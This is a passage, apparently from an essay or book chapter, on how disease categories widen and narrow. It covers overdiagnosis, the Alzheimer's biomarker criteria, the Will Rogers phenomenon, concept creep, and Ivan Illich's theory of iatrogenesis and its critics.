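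The American doctor James Phelps (2006) defended himself in an ironic letter to PLoS Medicine, *Confessions of a Disease Monger*. He wrote that drug companies paid him to teach family doctors to recognise bipolar disorder, and that he used the money to treat patients who had little money or no insurance. He said hundreds of people had thanked him for explaining bipolar II, a form of the illness with milder highs, and he could not recall anyone complaining that he had misled them. The thanks are good evidence that he helped some of them, but the lack of complaints is weak evidence about the rest because, as Hofmann argued about cancer screening, people diagnosed unnecessarily usually have no way of finding out.

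Amaral (2006), in *Defining Disease in the Information Age*, raised a more fundamental objection. He doubted that anyone but the patient could draw the line between health and disease, because virtually everyone has some of the symptoms discussed in the theme issue, and the benefit of treating them depends on how much they trouble the person. This is persuasive for restless legs, as long as the patient has heard about the treatment's side effects, such as nausea, as well as its benefits. It can't settle cases in which the patient feels nothing, as with high blood pressure or early changes in the brain.

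### Alzheimer's disease without symptoms

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques of a protein called amyloid and tangles of another called tau. Doctors long diagnosed the disease from failing memory and could confirm it only after death. In 2011 a panel convened by the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association, a patients' charity, proposed a "preclinical" stage, for research only, for people who had the brain changes but no symptoms. The panel is one of those in the 2013 study, and 26 of its 46 members had industry ties.

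In June 2024 a workgroup of the Alzheimer's Association, led by the Mayo Clinic radiologist Clifford Jack, published clinical criteria that allow doctors to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from biomarkers alone. One abnormal result on a core biomarker test, such as a brain scan for amyloid or an accurate blood test for a form of tau, is enough. Someone with an abnormal result and no symptoms is classed as stage 1. The workgroup included drug company employees as well as university researchers. It advised against testing people without symptoms in routine care.

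The American Geriatrics Society had called the draft premature. In November 2024 the International Working Group, a rival group of specialists led by the French neurologist Bruno Dubois, proposed that doctors diagnose Alzheimer's only in people with symptoms, and call most others with amyloid "at risk". A host of GeriPal, a podcast on geriatrics and palliative care, had asked who gets to define Alzheimer's and answered that corporations largely do, usually by redrawing a disease's boundaries.

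Reddy (2025), in *Redefining disease in the age of blood-based biomarkers*, goes further and attributes the proposal to drug manufacturers. He thinks it is no coincidence that the proposal came just as lecanemab and donanemab, two drugs that clear amyloid from the brain, reached the market. The timing is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the preclinical stage dates from 2011, long before either drug went on sale. But companies already had an interest in 2011. Eli Lilly, which was developing an amyloid drug called solanezumab, had ties to 14 of the 46 panel members.

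The new criteria widen the boundary, and the makers of drugs and tests stand to gain, but the claim about promotion is only partly established. Company employees helped write the criteria, but nobody has shown that they determined the result, and the advice against routine testing goes against their employers' interests.

Whether people will be worse off depends first on how many would ever have become ill. In pooled data published in 2015, about 10% of 50-year-olds and 44% of 90-year-olds with normal cognition had amyloid. Ron Brookmeyer and Nada Abdalla estimated in 2018 that a 65-year-old woman with amyloid but no other sign of the disease has a 29% chance of ever developing Alzheimer's dementia. They put the chance at 8% for a 90-year-old woman, so about 11 in 12 such women would die without developing it. The risk is higher for people who also have tau tangles or brain shrinkage.

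Blood tests make this a practical problem. Finding amyloid used to require an expensive scan or a spinal tap, which few people without symptoms would undergo. In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test for amyloid, but only for adults aged 55 and over with symptoms. Reddy accepts that such tests are useful in these patients when doctors combine them with memory tests. But a nurse can take a blood sample at any check-up, and diagnoses of low bone density spread quickly once cheap scanners made it easy to measure.

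When the workgroup published its criteria, no trial had shown that treating people without symptoms delays dementia, and a large trial of solanezumab in such people had found no benefit. A hypothetical drug that prevented a quarter of dementia cases would spare about 7 in 100 women with amyloid at age 65 and 2 in 100 at age 90. In the main trial of lecanemab, whose participants already had mild symptoms, about 13% of treated patients developed swelling in the brain, and about 3% had symptoms from it. On those figures, treatment might be worth having at 65 but probably not at 90, yet women of both ages would have stage 1 disease under the criteria.

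## How disease categories widen without a sales motive

A health service with no drug advertising and no industry money on its guideline panels would probably still diagnose more people each decade. Doctors, patients and teachers often have good reasons to prefer a wide category, and the people it harms rarely find out that it harmed them. Widening a category can also improve a disease's survival figures without helping anyone.

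### Missed cases and needless ones

A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The doctor considered a blocked bowel but suggested a constipation medicine first, to spare her the radiation of a CT scan, and told her to return if it didn't work. It didn't, and a scan the next day showed a hernia that was blocking her bowel and needed surgery. At a 2013 meeting described in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015), experts debated whether this was a diagnostic error. If she had only been constipated, most people would have called the same decision good practice.

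Nobody would have debated the case if the doctor had scanned her at once, found a harmless growth and had it checked every year. According to Zwaan and Singh, people mainly think of diagnostic error as underdiagnosis, and patients worry about missed diagnoses but know less about the consequences of unnecessary ones. Hindsight makes the imbalance worse because reviewers who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how obvious the right diagnosis was.

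Bulliard and Chiolero list doctors' fear of missing a disease, and of being sued for it, among the causes of overdiagnosis. A doctor who considers only the complaints she might receive leaves most of the harm out of the break-even rule, as many panels do. Zwaan and Singh add that a clinician who has repeatedly missed a condition may start looking for it too aggressively. Doctors don't learn the opposite lesson from overdiagnosis, because they can hardly ever tell which patients were overdiagnosed.

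### The patients specialists see

Suppose 1,000 people in a region have a mild abnormality, which becomes serious in 20 of them. All 20 end up at the hospital clinic, along with 30 of the others. The specialist there sees 50 patients, 40% of whom became seriously ill, although only 2% of everyone with the abnormality did. From that experience, she could honestly tell a guideline panel that the abnormality is dangerous. Patricia and Jacob Cohen named this error "the clinician's illusion" in 1984.

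Referral concentrates illness in this way throughout medicine. Perhaps 0.5% of breast screening images show cancer, but the share is much higher among images that a first reader has found suspicious, as *How one block of trials influences the next* points out. Family doctors see more of the 980 people who stay well. This may be one reason the American Academy of Family Physicians resisted the 130/80 blood pressure threshold, though its stated objections were mostly about method.

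### Sharper tests and useful labels

A new test can widen a category without anyone rewriting the definition. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that lodges in the lungs. In the late 1990s American hospitals began looking for these clots with a more sensitive CT scan, which brought many smaller clots into the category. Wiener, Schwartz and Woloshin reported in 2011 that diagnoses rose from 62 to 112 per 100,000 adults between 1998 and 2006, while deaths from embolism hardly changed, going from 12.3 to 11.9 per 100,000. Likely complications of the blood-thinning treatment rose from 3.1 to 5.3 per 100,000.

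A diagnosis can also bring money or help, as it does for English schoolchildren and for Americans who want a diabetes prevention course. In Texas in the 1990s, school districts received extra funds for each pupil they classified as disabled. The economist Julie Berry Cullen estimated that these incentives explained nearly 40% of the growth in the share of pupils classified this way. Many school staff may have wanted help for a struggling child. Cullen's estimate shows that funding affected the size of the category, but it does not show whether the additional children benefited.

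Public awareness may have a similar effect. *How spreading mental health information can be (un‐) helpful* argues that as more people seek help for a condition, clinicians come under pressure to diagnose it and may begin to diagnose people they would recently have considered just below the threshold. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes a possible spiral, in which high estimates of mental illness prompt awareness campaigns, the campaigns encourage people to interpret hardship as illness, and the estimates rise again. Both accounts are plausible, but the first offers no new data. The English review found that people now coming forward are no less impaired than earlier patients, which counts against the first account, at least for ADHD and autism.

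### The Will Rogers phenomenon

Suppose that 1,000 people have a disease and 200 of them die within five years, a death rate of 20%. A panel then widens the definition to include 1,000 people with mild cases, 20 of whom die over the same period. The disease now has 2,000 patients and 220 deaths, so its death rate falls to 11% even though the change has saved nobody.

| | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
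|---|---|---|
| People with the diagnosis | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths among them | 200 (20%) | 220 (11%) |
| People without it | 99,000 | 98,000 |
| Deaths among them | 510 (0.52%) | 490 (0.50%) |
| All deaths in the town | 710 | 710 |

The death rate also falls slightly among people without the diagnosis. The 1,000 mild cases are healthier than the average patient but less healthy than the average person without the disease, so moving them into the diagnosed group lowers the death rate in both groups. This is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American humorist who is supposed to have joked that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* quotes the remark.

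The physician Alvan Feinstein and his colleagues introduced the term "Will Rogers phenomenon" in 1985. They found that lung cancer patients treated in 1977 survived longer, stage for stage, than patients treated between 1953 and 1964. Newer scans had revealed hidden spread in some of the 1977 patients, so doctors assigned them a later stage. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms instead, the improvement disappeared.

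In the embolism study, the share of diagnosed patients who died in hospital fell from 12.1% to 7.8%, although the death rate in the population barely changed. A hospital that looked only at its own patients would have concluded that its care had greatly improved. Better treatment may have contributed, but if it had been the main cause, the population death rate should have fallen too.

The illusion can even hide harm. If treating the 1,000 mild cases in the invented town killed 10 people, the death rate among patients would be 11.5%. That would still look like a large improvement on 20%, even though 10 more people had died.

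Survival figures can serve as evidence for the policy that produced them. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* makes this argument about a standard for lung cancer surgery that asks surgeons to examine more lymph nodes. A more thorough search finds more hidden spread and so moves some patients from the group without spread to the group with it. This raises survival in both groups, which makes the standard appear to work. Moving patients between groups does not change survival across all patients, and large recent studies of early lung cancer have found no improvement in that measure.

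Reclassification can still be worthwhile. When one British cancer network applied a new staging system to oesophageal cancer, 11.9% of patients changed stage, and survival figures for the two earliest stages changed because patients had been regrouped. But the new stages predicted outcomes better than the old ones, according to *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer*.

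### Grateful patients

Patients' experience can be as misleading as the death rates. An independent British review led by Michael Marmot, which Bulliard and Chiolero cite, estimated that breast screening overdiagnoses about three women for each life it saves. All four women were treated for cancer and are alive, so each has the same reason to think that screening saved her. If a sharper scan doubled overdiagnosis and saved no more lives, seven women would have that reason instead of four. Angela Raffle and Muir Gray described this popularity paradox in their 2007 textbook on screening.

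In a 2004 survey of 500 Americans by Schwartz, Woloshin and two colleagues, more than 40% of those who had experienced a false alarm from screening described it as very frightening or the most frightening time of their lives, yet 98% were glad to have had the test. They were glad even though they knew the result had been wrong, so a woman who never learns that her cancer was overdiagnosed is unlikely to be less grateful.

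Survivors can speak at fundraising events and ask politicians for wider screening, but overdiagnosed people cannot campaign against it as a group because they don't know they were overdiagnosed.

### Widening a category as its cases grow rare

Doctors and panels may also widen categories without noticing. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments, each with 21 to 91 Harvard students. In the first, students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mixture did not change.

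Warning the students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the shift, and neither did asking them to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent people reduced the shift by about 30% in the study's statistical model. When blue dots became more common instead, the students' idea of blue narrowed.

The effect found with colours also occurred with faces and ethical judgements. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see milder ones as threats. In the last experiment, 84 students acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people an itch-causing plant and tell them it was a remedy for itching. Levari and colleagues suggest that organisations which reduce a problem may not notice their success because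 they start counting milder cases.

Later work has confirmed the effect, but only under some conditions. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed 51 people's answers. The category widened when people received no feedback, but narrowed when the computer told them after each dot whether they were right. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the range of the rarer category grew at the same time. They also cite experiments in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

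The evidence from medicine is weaker:

| Study | Task | Result when cases became rare |
|---|---|---|
| Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* | 138 German students judged whether 240 short descriptions showed mental illness | A small widening (p = 0.02) |
| Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Hip fracture or not?* | Doctors and medical students looked for fractures on X-rays | Specialists leaned away from "fracture" and others leaned towards it |
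| Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* | 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looked for abnormal blood cells | No reliable change without feedback, and stricter judgments with it |

Speerforck and colleagues excluded students of medicine and psychology. They estimate that their study had only a 65% chance of detecting an effect of the size they found. In the X-ray study, specialists and others differed (p = 0.04), but neither group's shift was statistically significant. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude that the opposite effect, in which people miss more cases when cases are rare, is more consistent.

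Clinicians seldom get the full and immediate feedback given in these experiments, and they are more likely to hear about the cases they missed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, by Schwark and colleagues, reports experiments closer to this situation. People doing a visual search task were falsely told that some of their correct "nothing there" answers were misses, and they became readier to report a target. If doctors respond the same way, blame for missed cases would loosen their criteria whether or not the disease was becoming rarer.

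None of these experiments tested a guideline panel, which works from written evidence over months or years. The history of diabetes also fits the theory badly. Diabetes was becoming more common in the United States when the Expert Committee lowered the diagnostic threshold in 1997, but the dot experiments imply that a category should narrow as its cases become more common. Levari's effect is well established for quick judgments without feedback, but nobody has shown that it explains why panels widen disease definitions.

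### Concept creep

The Australian psychologist Nick Haslam proposed a broader idea, concept creep, in 2016. He argued that over several decades psychologists had stretched the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice to cover new kinds of case and milder ones. Trauma, for example, once meant a physical injury and came to include psychological harm, and then harm from less extreme events. Haslam suspected that growing sensitivity to harm was behind the trend, and he thought the trend had both good and bad effects.

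Haslam's examples are persuasive, but tests of the idea have had mixed results. He and his colleagues expected to find that people had come to use "anxiety" and "depression" in milder contexts over time. Their 2023 study of large collections of text found instead that the words surrounding both terms had become more severe, perhaps because people increasingly used the terms in a clinical sense. That still suggests that people see more distress as illness.

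The most direct test of whether diagnosis has widened is a 2020 meta-analysis by Fabiano and Haslam. They pooled 123 studies in which researchers had applied successive editions of the DSM to the same people. From the third edition to the fifth, newer editions did not lead to more diagnoses overall, although the criteria for some disorders had loosened. Concept creep therefore describes how psychologists and the public use words better than it describes the manual as a whole. Clinicians could still apply unchanged criteria more loosely, which this method would not detect.

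### Taking the word "cancer" away

Disease categories can also narrow. Until 2016, pathologists classified the encapsulated follicular variant of papillary carcinoma, a thyroid tumour that stayed within its capsule, as cancer. Many patients had their whole thyroid removed and then took radioactive iodine. An international group led by Yuri Nikiforov studied 109 patients whose tumours had not invaded the capsule and whose doctors had followed them for 10 to 26 years. All were alive with no sign of disease. Among 101 patients whose tumours had invaded, 12 had a bad outcome, including two who died.

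The group renamed the non-invasive tumour "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP, leaving out the word "carcinoma". None of the 109 people had a bad outcome, which is strong evidence of low risk, but a true risk of up to about 3% could produce the same result. After reports that a few such tumours had spread to lymph nodes, the group tightened the criteria in 2018.

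This narrowing was easier than most. Pathologists name the tumour only after a surgeon has removed it and they can examine its whole capsule, so the new name leaves nothing dangerous inside the patient. Pathologists also control the classification, so a small group could change it without first persuading insurers or the public. Patients lost little by giving up the label, because they still had surgery and avoided further treatment.

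Low-grade prostate cancer meets fewer of these conditions. In 2022 the urologist Scott Eggener and his colleagues, who included a patient, proposed that doctors stop using the word "cancer" for the lowest grade, Gleason 6. This grade almost never spreads. In a 2012 review of more than 14,000 men whose removed prostates had been graded 6 or lower, 22 had apparent spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers could re-examine tissue from 19 of them, and all 19 had a higher-grade tumour. Eggener's group argued that the word frightens men into surgery or radiation that can leave them impotent or incontinent.

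Opponents of renaming these tumours reply that under the microscope they invade surrounding tissue as cancers do, and that men without a cancer diagnosis might stop coming for check-ups. Their best argument is that a biopsy can miss a more serious cancer because it takes only a few thin cores from the prostate. Jonathan Epstein and his colleagues found in 2012 that about 36% of men with a grade of 6 or lower on biopsy had a higher grade once surgeons removed the prostate. The figure is probably lower for a typical patient today, because men who choose surgery may have had more worrying signs than others and scans now guide biopsies better. But a doctor who told a man that he did not have cancer, and then found that the biopsy had missed one, would face the kind of blame that discourages narrowing disease categories. The World Health Organization's 2022 classification kept the name "cancer".

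Narrowing a disease category also makes the statistics look worse. In the invented town, removing the 1,000 mild cases from the wide category would raise the death rate from 11% back to 20%, though nobody's health had changed. A hospital that stopped counting harmless prostate tumours as cancer would report a higher death rate among its cancer patients.

Doctors have meanwhile reduced treatment of low-risk prostate cancer without renaming it. In a large American registry, the share of men with the disease who chose monitoring over immediate treatment rose from about 27% in 2014 to about 60% in 2021. These men avoid or postpone the side effects of treatment, but they still have to tell their families and insurers that they have cancer.

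## Iatrogenesis: harm done by institutions that pursue health

Iatrogenesis, from the Greek words for "healer" and "origin", usually means harm caused by medical care. It includes side effects and hospital infections as well as mistakes. A man who becomes impotent after surgery for a prostate cancer that would never have troubled him has suffered iatrogenic harm, even if his surgeon did everything well. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis realised that doctors at his Vienna hospital were carrying infection from the autopsy room to women giving birth, many of whom died of childbed fever.

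In *Medical Nemesis* (1975), the Austrian-born priest and social critic Ivan Illich extended the word "iatrogenesis" to harm that medical institutions do to whole societies. He opened the book by calling the medical establishment "a major threat to health". According to Social Science Space's *Pandemic Nemesis* (2024), few of his ideas were new. He combined findings from medical sociology and epidemiology with a view of society drawn from Catholic tradition, and he had already attacked schools and transport on similar grounds.

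### Three kinds of harm

Illich used the term "clinical iatrogenesis" for direct injury from drugs, doctors and hospitals. He included harm from the tests and treatments doctors order to protect themselves from lawsuits. He thought most of the damage came from well-trained people following accepted practice, so suing bad doctors would not prevent it.

Social iatrogenesis is ill health that results from the way a society organises medical care. Illich's examples include people who depend on doctors for things they once managed themselves, and homes that are no longer fit places to be born or die in. The concept overlaps with medicalization as Zola and Conrad describe it, but their term also covers beneficial changes.

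Cultural iatrogenesis is the loss of people's own ways of bearing pain, ageing and death. Illich called it "the paralysis of healthy responses to suffering, impairment, and death", and considered it the worst of the three kinds of iatrogenesis he described.

One patient could suffer all three kinds of iatrogenesis. Suppose a drug for an old woman's heart failure damages her kidneys, which is clinical iatrogenesis. It is social iatrogenesis if her family can't nurse her at home because nobody has taught them how and the insurer pays only for hospital care. It is cultural iatrogenesis if she and her family can see her approaching death only as a failure of treatment.

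### Counterproductivity

Illich thought that medicine had grown so large that it was defeating its own purpose. In *Medical Nemesis* he called this counterproductivity, which occurs when using an institution deprives society of what the institution was meant to provide. Roads built for cars, for instance, can fill with so much traffic that people who used to cycle to work no longer can.

Counterproductivity differs from high cost, from pollution and other burdens on bystanders, and from diminishing returns, where each extra unit of care does less good than the last. An invented example, in which 100 people fall ill under different levels of medical spending, shows why.

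| Medical spending | Recover through medicine | Cope by themselves or with family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Low | 30 | 48 | 78 |
| Medium | 45 | 42 | 87 |
| High | 52 | 32 | 84 |
| Very high | 55 | 20 | 75 |

When spending rises from medium to high, medicine helps 7 more people, but 10 others lose the ability to cope, so the total falls by 3. A ministry that counted only recoveries through medicine would record progress at every step. Illich complained that official statistics leave out what people do for themselves, but he gave no such figures and did not say how to find the turning point.

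His case that rich countries had already passed it has four premises:

1. Medical care has contributed little to longer life.
2. The harm it does grows as it reaches more people.
3. Its monopoly weakens people's ability to care for themselves and each other.
4. Professionals can't correct this, because they decide who needs treatment.

He concluded that health would improve only if lay people took back much of their care and the law limited doctors' monopoly.

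### How much medicine lengthened life

Illich's best evidence concerned infectious disease. In New York, the yearly death rate from tuberculosis fell from about 700 in 1812 to 370 in 1882, when Robert Koch isolated the bacterium, and to 48 after the Second World War, a fall of 93% before antibiotics were routine. (Illich gives these rates per 10,000, but 7% of the city can't have died of tuberculosis every year, so they are almost certainly per 100,000.) Nearly 90% of the fall in children's deaths from scarlet fever, diphtheria, whooping cough and measles between 1860 and 1965 came before antibiotics and widespread immunisation.

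John and Sonja McKinlay reached a similar result in 1977. They estimated that medical measures against the main infectious diseases explained at most 3.5% of the fall in American mortality since 1900. Illich attributed the rest mainly to better nutrition, an explanation that has held up less well. The historian Simon Szreter argued in 1988 that clean water, sewers and active local government deserved much more of the credit. *Political Nemesis*, a review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, likewise said that sanitary engineers had probably saved more lives than all the doctors in history.

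Illich's result depends partly on how he classified the evidence. He counted smallpox vaccination, water treatment and midwives' soap as nonmedical because lay people could use them without a doctor, though he admitted that doctors had first recognised the value of many such measures. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected in 1975 that this denied medicine credit for one of its major services, teaching people about hygiene. The reviewer added that a cure matters far more to a patient with tuberculosis than knowing that the disease is becoming rare.

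Drugs can also save many lives when deaths from a disease have long been falling. As Illich said, most of the fall in scarlet fever deaths came before sulfa drugs, the first effective treatment for many bacterial infections. But Seema Jayachandran and colleagues estimated in 2010 that these drugs cut the remaining American deaths from the disease by 52 to 65% between 1937 and 1943.

Medicine has accounted for a larger share of the gains in life expectancy since the middle of the twentieth century than it did before. Bunker (1997), in *Ivan Illich and the Pursuit of Health*, wrote that medicine "now makes a large contribution to health". In 1994 he and two colleagues had credited it with about 5 of the 30 years that American life expectancy gained over the century. Those 5 years included about half of the 7 or so gained since 1950, which leaves about 1.5 of the 23 gained before 1950, or 7%.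 Jason Buxbaum and colleagues later attributed 48% of the American gain between 1990 and 2015 to drugs and other medical care. Such estimates assume that treatments work about as well in ordinary practice as in trials, so they may be too high. Even so, Illich was roughly right about medicine's effect on life expectancy in the century before 1950, but wrong about its effect in the years when he was writing.

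Illich accepted blood pressure drugs for the few people with dangerously high pressure, but thought that for 10 to 20 million other Americans the risk of serious harm far outweighed any proven benefit. A 1970 trial in American veterans had already found that treating men with a diastolic pressure of 90 to 114 cut their five-year risk of complications such as stroke and heart failure from 55% to 18%, though most of the benefit went to men above 105. In 1979 a trial of nearly 11,000 people, most of them with milder hypertension, found 17% fewer deaths with organised treatment than with ordinary care. Illich was wrong about most of the people he had in mind, though his doubt is more reasonable for the low-risk adults newly classed as hypertensive since 2017.

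The physician David Horrobin replied to Illich in his book *Medical Hubris* (1978). He saw some truth in the complaint about medical overreach, but argued that Illich overstated it and undervalued medicine's measurable benefits. The blood pressure trials are good evidence for Horrobin's view.

Navarro (1975), a Marxist health policy scholar at Johns Hopkins University, raised a different objection in *The Industrialization of Fetishism or the Fetishism of Industrialization*. He pointed out that Illich judged medicine by deaths and cures, just as the doctors he criticised did. Most illness in rich countries is chronic, so a better measure would be whether care reduces disability and discomfort. A hip replacement, for example, adds little to life expectancy but may let someone walk to the shops again.

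### Harm and reach

Illich reported that one in five patients in a typical research hospital acquired an illness from their care, and that one in thirty of these cases was fatal, or about 1 death per 150 patients. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed 1984 records from New York hospitals and found that care injured 3.7% of patients and that about 14% of those died, or 1 in 200 overall. David Bates and colleagues studied 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 and found harmful events in 23.6% of admissions, but only 7 deaths in 2,809 admissions, or 1 in 400. The three studies defined and searched for harm differently, so they can't establish a trend, but they show no sign of growing danger to hospital patients.

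The Global Burden of Disease study estimated that adverse effects of medical treatment killed 142,000 people worldwide in 2013, up from 94,000 in 1990. That is a 51% rise, while the world's population grew by about 35%. But more people also benefited from treatment, and Illich's argument holds only if harm grows faster than benefit.

By the break-even rule, a treatment starts to do more harm than good once doctors extend it to people whose risk is too low for the benefit to outweigh the side effects. This defines Illich's turning point precisely, but the point is different for each treatment. South Korea went far past it with thyroid scans, while many countries still fail to give blood pressure pills to people who have had a stroke. Cutting medical care across the board would therefore remove useful treatments as well as useless ones.

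### Losing the habit of self-care

In *Medical Nemesis*, Illich distinguished ordinary monopolies, which corner a market, from "radical" ones, which stop people from doing things for themselves. He thought medicine had become a radical monopoly by turning remedies that families once used freely into prescription drugs.

His evidence that people had lost the ability to cope was weak. He compared surveys from 1943 to 1951, in which 75% of people reported an illness in the previous month, with a 1972 study in which 95% had felt unwell in the previous two weeks. The questions were different, and someone with a slight headache might answer no to the first and yes to the second.

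A randomized trial of treatments for sore throat provides much better evidence that unnecessary care can teach people to rely on doctors. In the 1990s Paul Little and colleagues randomly assigned 716 patients in England to receive antibiotics at once, no antibiotics, or a prescription to collect a few days later if they needed it. About the same proportion in each group felt better by the third day. But 87% of those given antibiotics at once believed that the drugs worked, compared with 55% of those given none, and 79% intended to see a doctor for their next sore throat, compared with 54%. Over the following year or so, 38% of those given antibiotics at once came back with another sore throat, compared with 27% of the other two groups. This amounts to about one extra returning patient for every nine immediate prescriptions.

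Doctors can also teach patients to manage their own care. In a 2010 English trial by Richard McManus and colleagues, people with high blood pressure measured it at home and adjusted their own drugs under an agreed plan. After a year, their systolic pressure was 5.4 mmHg lower than in patients under usual care. Illich would probably have approved, since he thought most useful treatments were cheap and simple enough for families to apply, and gave the pregnancy test as an example.

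Illich wanted to go much further and make medicines available without prescription. TheCollector's *Ivan Illich's Medical Nemesis* describes this proposal and the philosopher Jessica Flanagan's later defence of a right to self-medication. This right is easiest to defend when a mistake hurts only the person who makes it, but careless use of antibiotics also breeds resistant bacteria, which infect other people. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubted that anyone would gain by replacing a dentist with an amateur who had instructions and "deep personal concern".

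### The steelworkers who learned they had high blood pressure

A diagnosis could cause social harm even without treatment, if people who feel well begin to behave as though they were ill. The best-known evidence comes from a Canadian steelworks, where Sackett, Haynes and colleagues studied 230 men with high blood pressure (*Randomised clinical trial of strategies for improving medication compliance in primary hypertension*, 1975). They randomly assigned the men to see either a company doctor during their shifts or their own doctor outside working hours, and to be taught about the condition or not.

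The researchers then compared sick leave before and after screening. *Increased absenteeism from work after detection and labeling of hypertensive patients* (1978), by Haynes, Sackett and colleagues, reports that the patients' absence rose by 5.2 days a year, or 80%, while absence in the whole workforce rose by 9%. The patients' figures imply an increase from about 6.5 days to 11.7. The standard error was 2.3 days, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 day to 10.

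Absence from work rose among men who learned from screening that they had high blood pressure, whether or not they started drugs, so side effects can't be the main explanation. The rise did not depend on how high a man's pressure was or how well treatment controlled it. Men who often failed to take their tablets missed more work.

This looks very much like an effect of the label, but the trial didn't test that directly, because the researchers randomised the follow-up and the lessons, not the diagnosis. They could hardly have withheld the diagnosis from men who needed treatment. Some of the extra absence may have been for medical appointments.

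Johnston, Gibson and colleagues (1984) followed up the same 230 men and compared them with 230 coworkers who had normal blood pressure. Sick leave among the men with high blood pressure stayed higher for four years. In the fifth year they earned an average of 1,093 Canadian dollars less, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before screening. The loss was no smaller among men who already knew about their high blood pressure before screening, so the condition itself, or something that goes with it, may explain part of the difference. The two groups reported similar psychological well-being. Johnston and colleagues wanted the results confirmed in other workplaces before anyone used them to judge the cost of screening.

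In 2010, Mark Hamer and colleagues used survey data on about 33,000 British adults to examine whether psychological distress was linked to high blood pressure itself or to knowing about it. Compared with people with normal blood pressure, those who knew they had high blood pressure had 57% higher odds of distress, while those who had it without knowing were no more distressed. But anxious people may see doctors more often and so be more likely to find out, which would produce the same pattern.

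Reviews of screening are more reassuring. Christine Shaw, Keith Abrams and Theresa Marteau found in 1999 that people who received bad news from a test were often more anxious and depressed in the first month, but the difference mostly faded. In 2011 Rachel Collins, Luz Lopez and Marteau pooled randomised trials of screening and found no lasting effect on anxiety, depression or quality of life. Most participants received good news, so harm to the few who did not might not show up in the averages. The reviews also don't contradict the steelworker studies, in which the men stayed at home more often without reporting that they felt worse.

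Even a small effect on sick leave could matter when millions of people receive a diagnosis. Among the low-risk adults whom the 2025 American guideline made eligible for drugs, preventing one heart attack, stroke or case of heart failure may require treating about 417 people for ten years. If each of them took 18 extra days off over four years after being diagnosed, about what the steelworkers took after subtracting the rise in the whole workforce, they would together miss about 7,500 days of work, or 30 working years. The effect is probably much weaker now that the diagnosis is so common, but at a tenth of the size they would still lose three working years for each event avoided.

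### Who decides what people need

Illich claims that doctors can't correct their own excesses because they have the power to define illness. A doctor can tell a healthy person that he needs treatment, whereas a car maker has to persuade people that they want a car. In *Medical Nemesis* Illich illustrates this with the British National Health Service, whose founders expected costs to fall as treatment reduced the amount of illness. But one regional screening programme found only 67 people in 1,000 completely fit and referred half of those screened to a doctor.

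For this reason he distrusted the usual reforms. An American law of the early 1970s required committees of doctors to set standards of care for patients on public insurance. Illich thought the committees would guarantee that patients got what doctors considered good care, but would not check whether it improved their health. He also thought that giving poor people equal access to medicine would expose them equally to its harms.

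Illich's view of access has since had a fair test, in which more access to the American health system saved lives on average. In 2017 the US government sent letters about health insurance to 3.9 million households, chosen at random from the 4.5 million that had paid a penalty for lacking it. Jacob Goldin and colleagues found that the letters led more people to get insurance and reduced deaths among those aged 45 to 64, by about one for every 1,648 people in that age group who were sent a letter.

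Doctors have also criticised themselves more than Illich's theory predicts. Philip Rhodes, a doctor in Adelaide, replied to him in the *British Medical Journal* that doctors had already said everything in the book. Illich took much of his evidence from medical journals and from the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane, who wanted health services to use only treatments that trials had shown to work. The members of the Korean committee that advised against thyroid screening were professionals, as were the researchers who studied the steelworkers. Illich could answer that such corrections are slow and rare, since guideline panels widen disease definitions far more often than they narrow them. His premise is true as a general tendency, but it has exceptions.

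Patients also help to define need. The Socialist Health Association's *A New Kind of Doctor* (1988) describes the public, encouraged by the press, as "far more credulous than its doctors". It suggests that British doctors were more sceptical than most because they worked in a free public service and had less reason to deceive their patients.

### Navarro's reply

Navarro thought Illich had blamed the wrong people. In Navarro's account, people depend on medicine for the same reason they depend on other purchases. Most workers have no control over their work and look for satisfaction in what they buy, including pills, and a capitalist economy needs them to keep buying. Doctors administer this dependence but don't create it. They don't control the health sector either, because owners and managers of large companies dominate insurers, foundations and medical schools. As evidence, Navarro pointed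 out that Britain introduced national health insurance in 1911 over the medical profession's opposition.

Illich's remedies included ending the licensing of healers and giving individuals more responsibility for their health. Navarro compared these proposals to the ideas of the free-market economist Milton Friedman, and thought they would not address the causes of illness at work.

Illich denied that class exploitation was the fundamental cause of iatrogenesis. Soviet medicine had no shareholders, yet between 1960 and 1972 the number of doctors and hospital days per person seems to have doubled and costs rose by about 260%. Navarro replied that the Soviet party had itself become a ruling class and ran medicine to suit its own needs. That may be true, but no example could refute him if every government that expands medicine counts as a ruling class.

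The history of disease categories partly supports each of them. Merck's campaign for cheap bone scanners is the kind of case Navarro had in mind. But commercial power doesn't explain why South Korea's government offered free screening, or why a doctor who fears missing a case orders another scan.

### How much to bear

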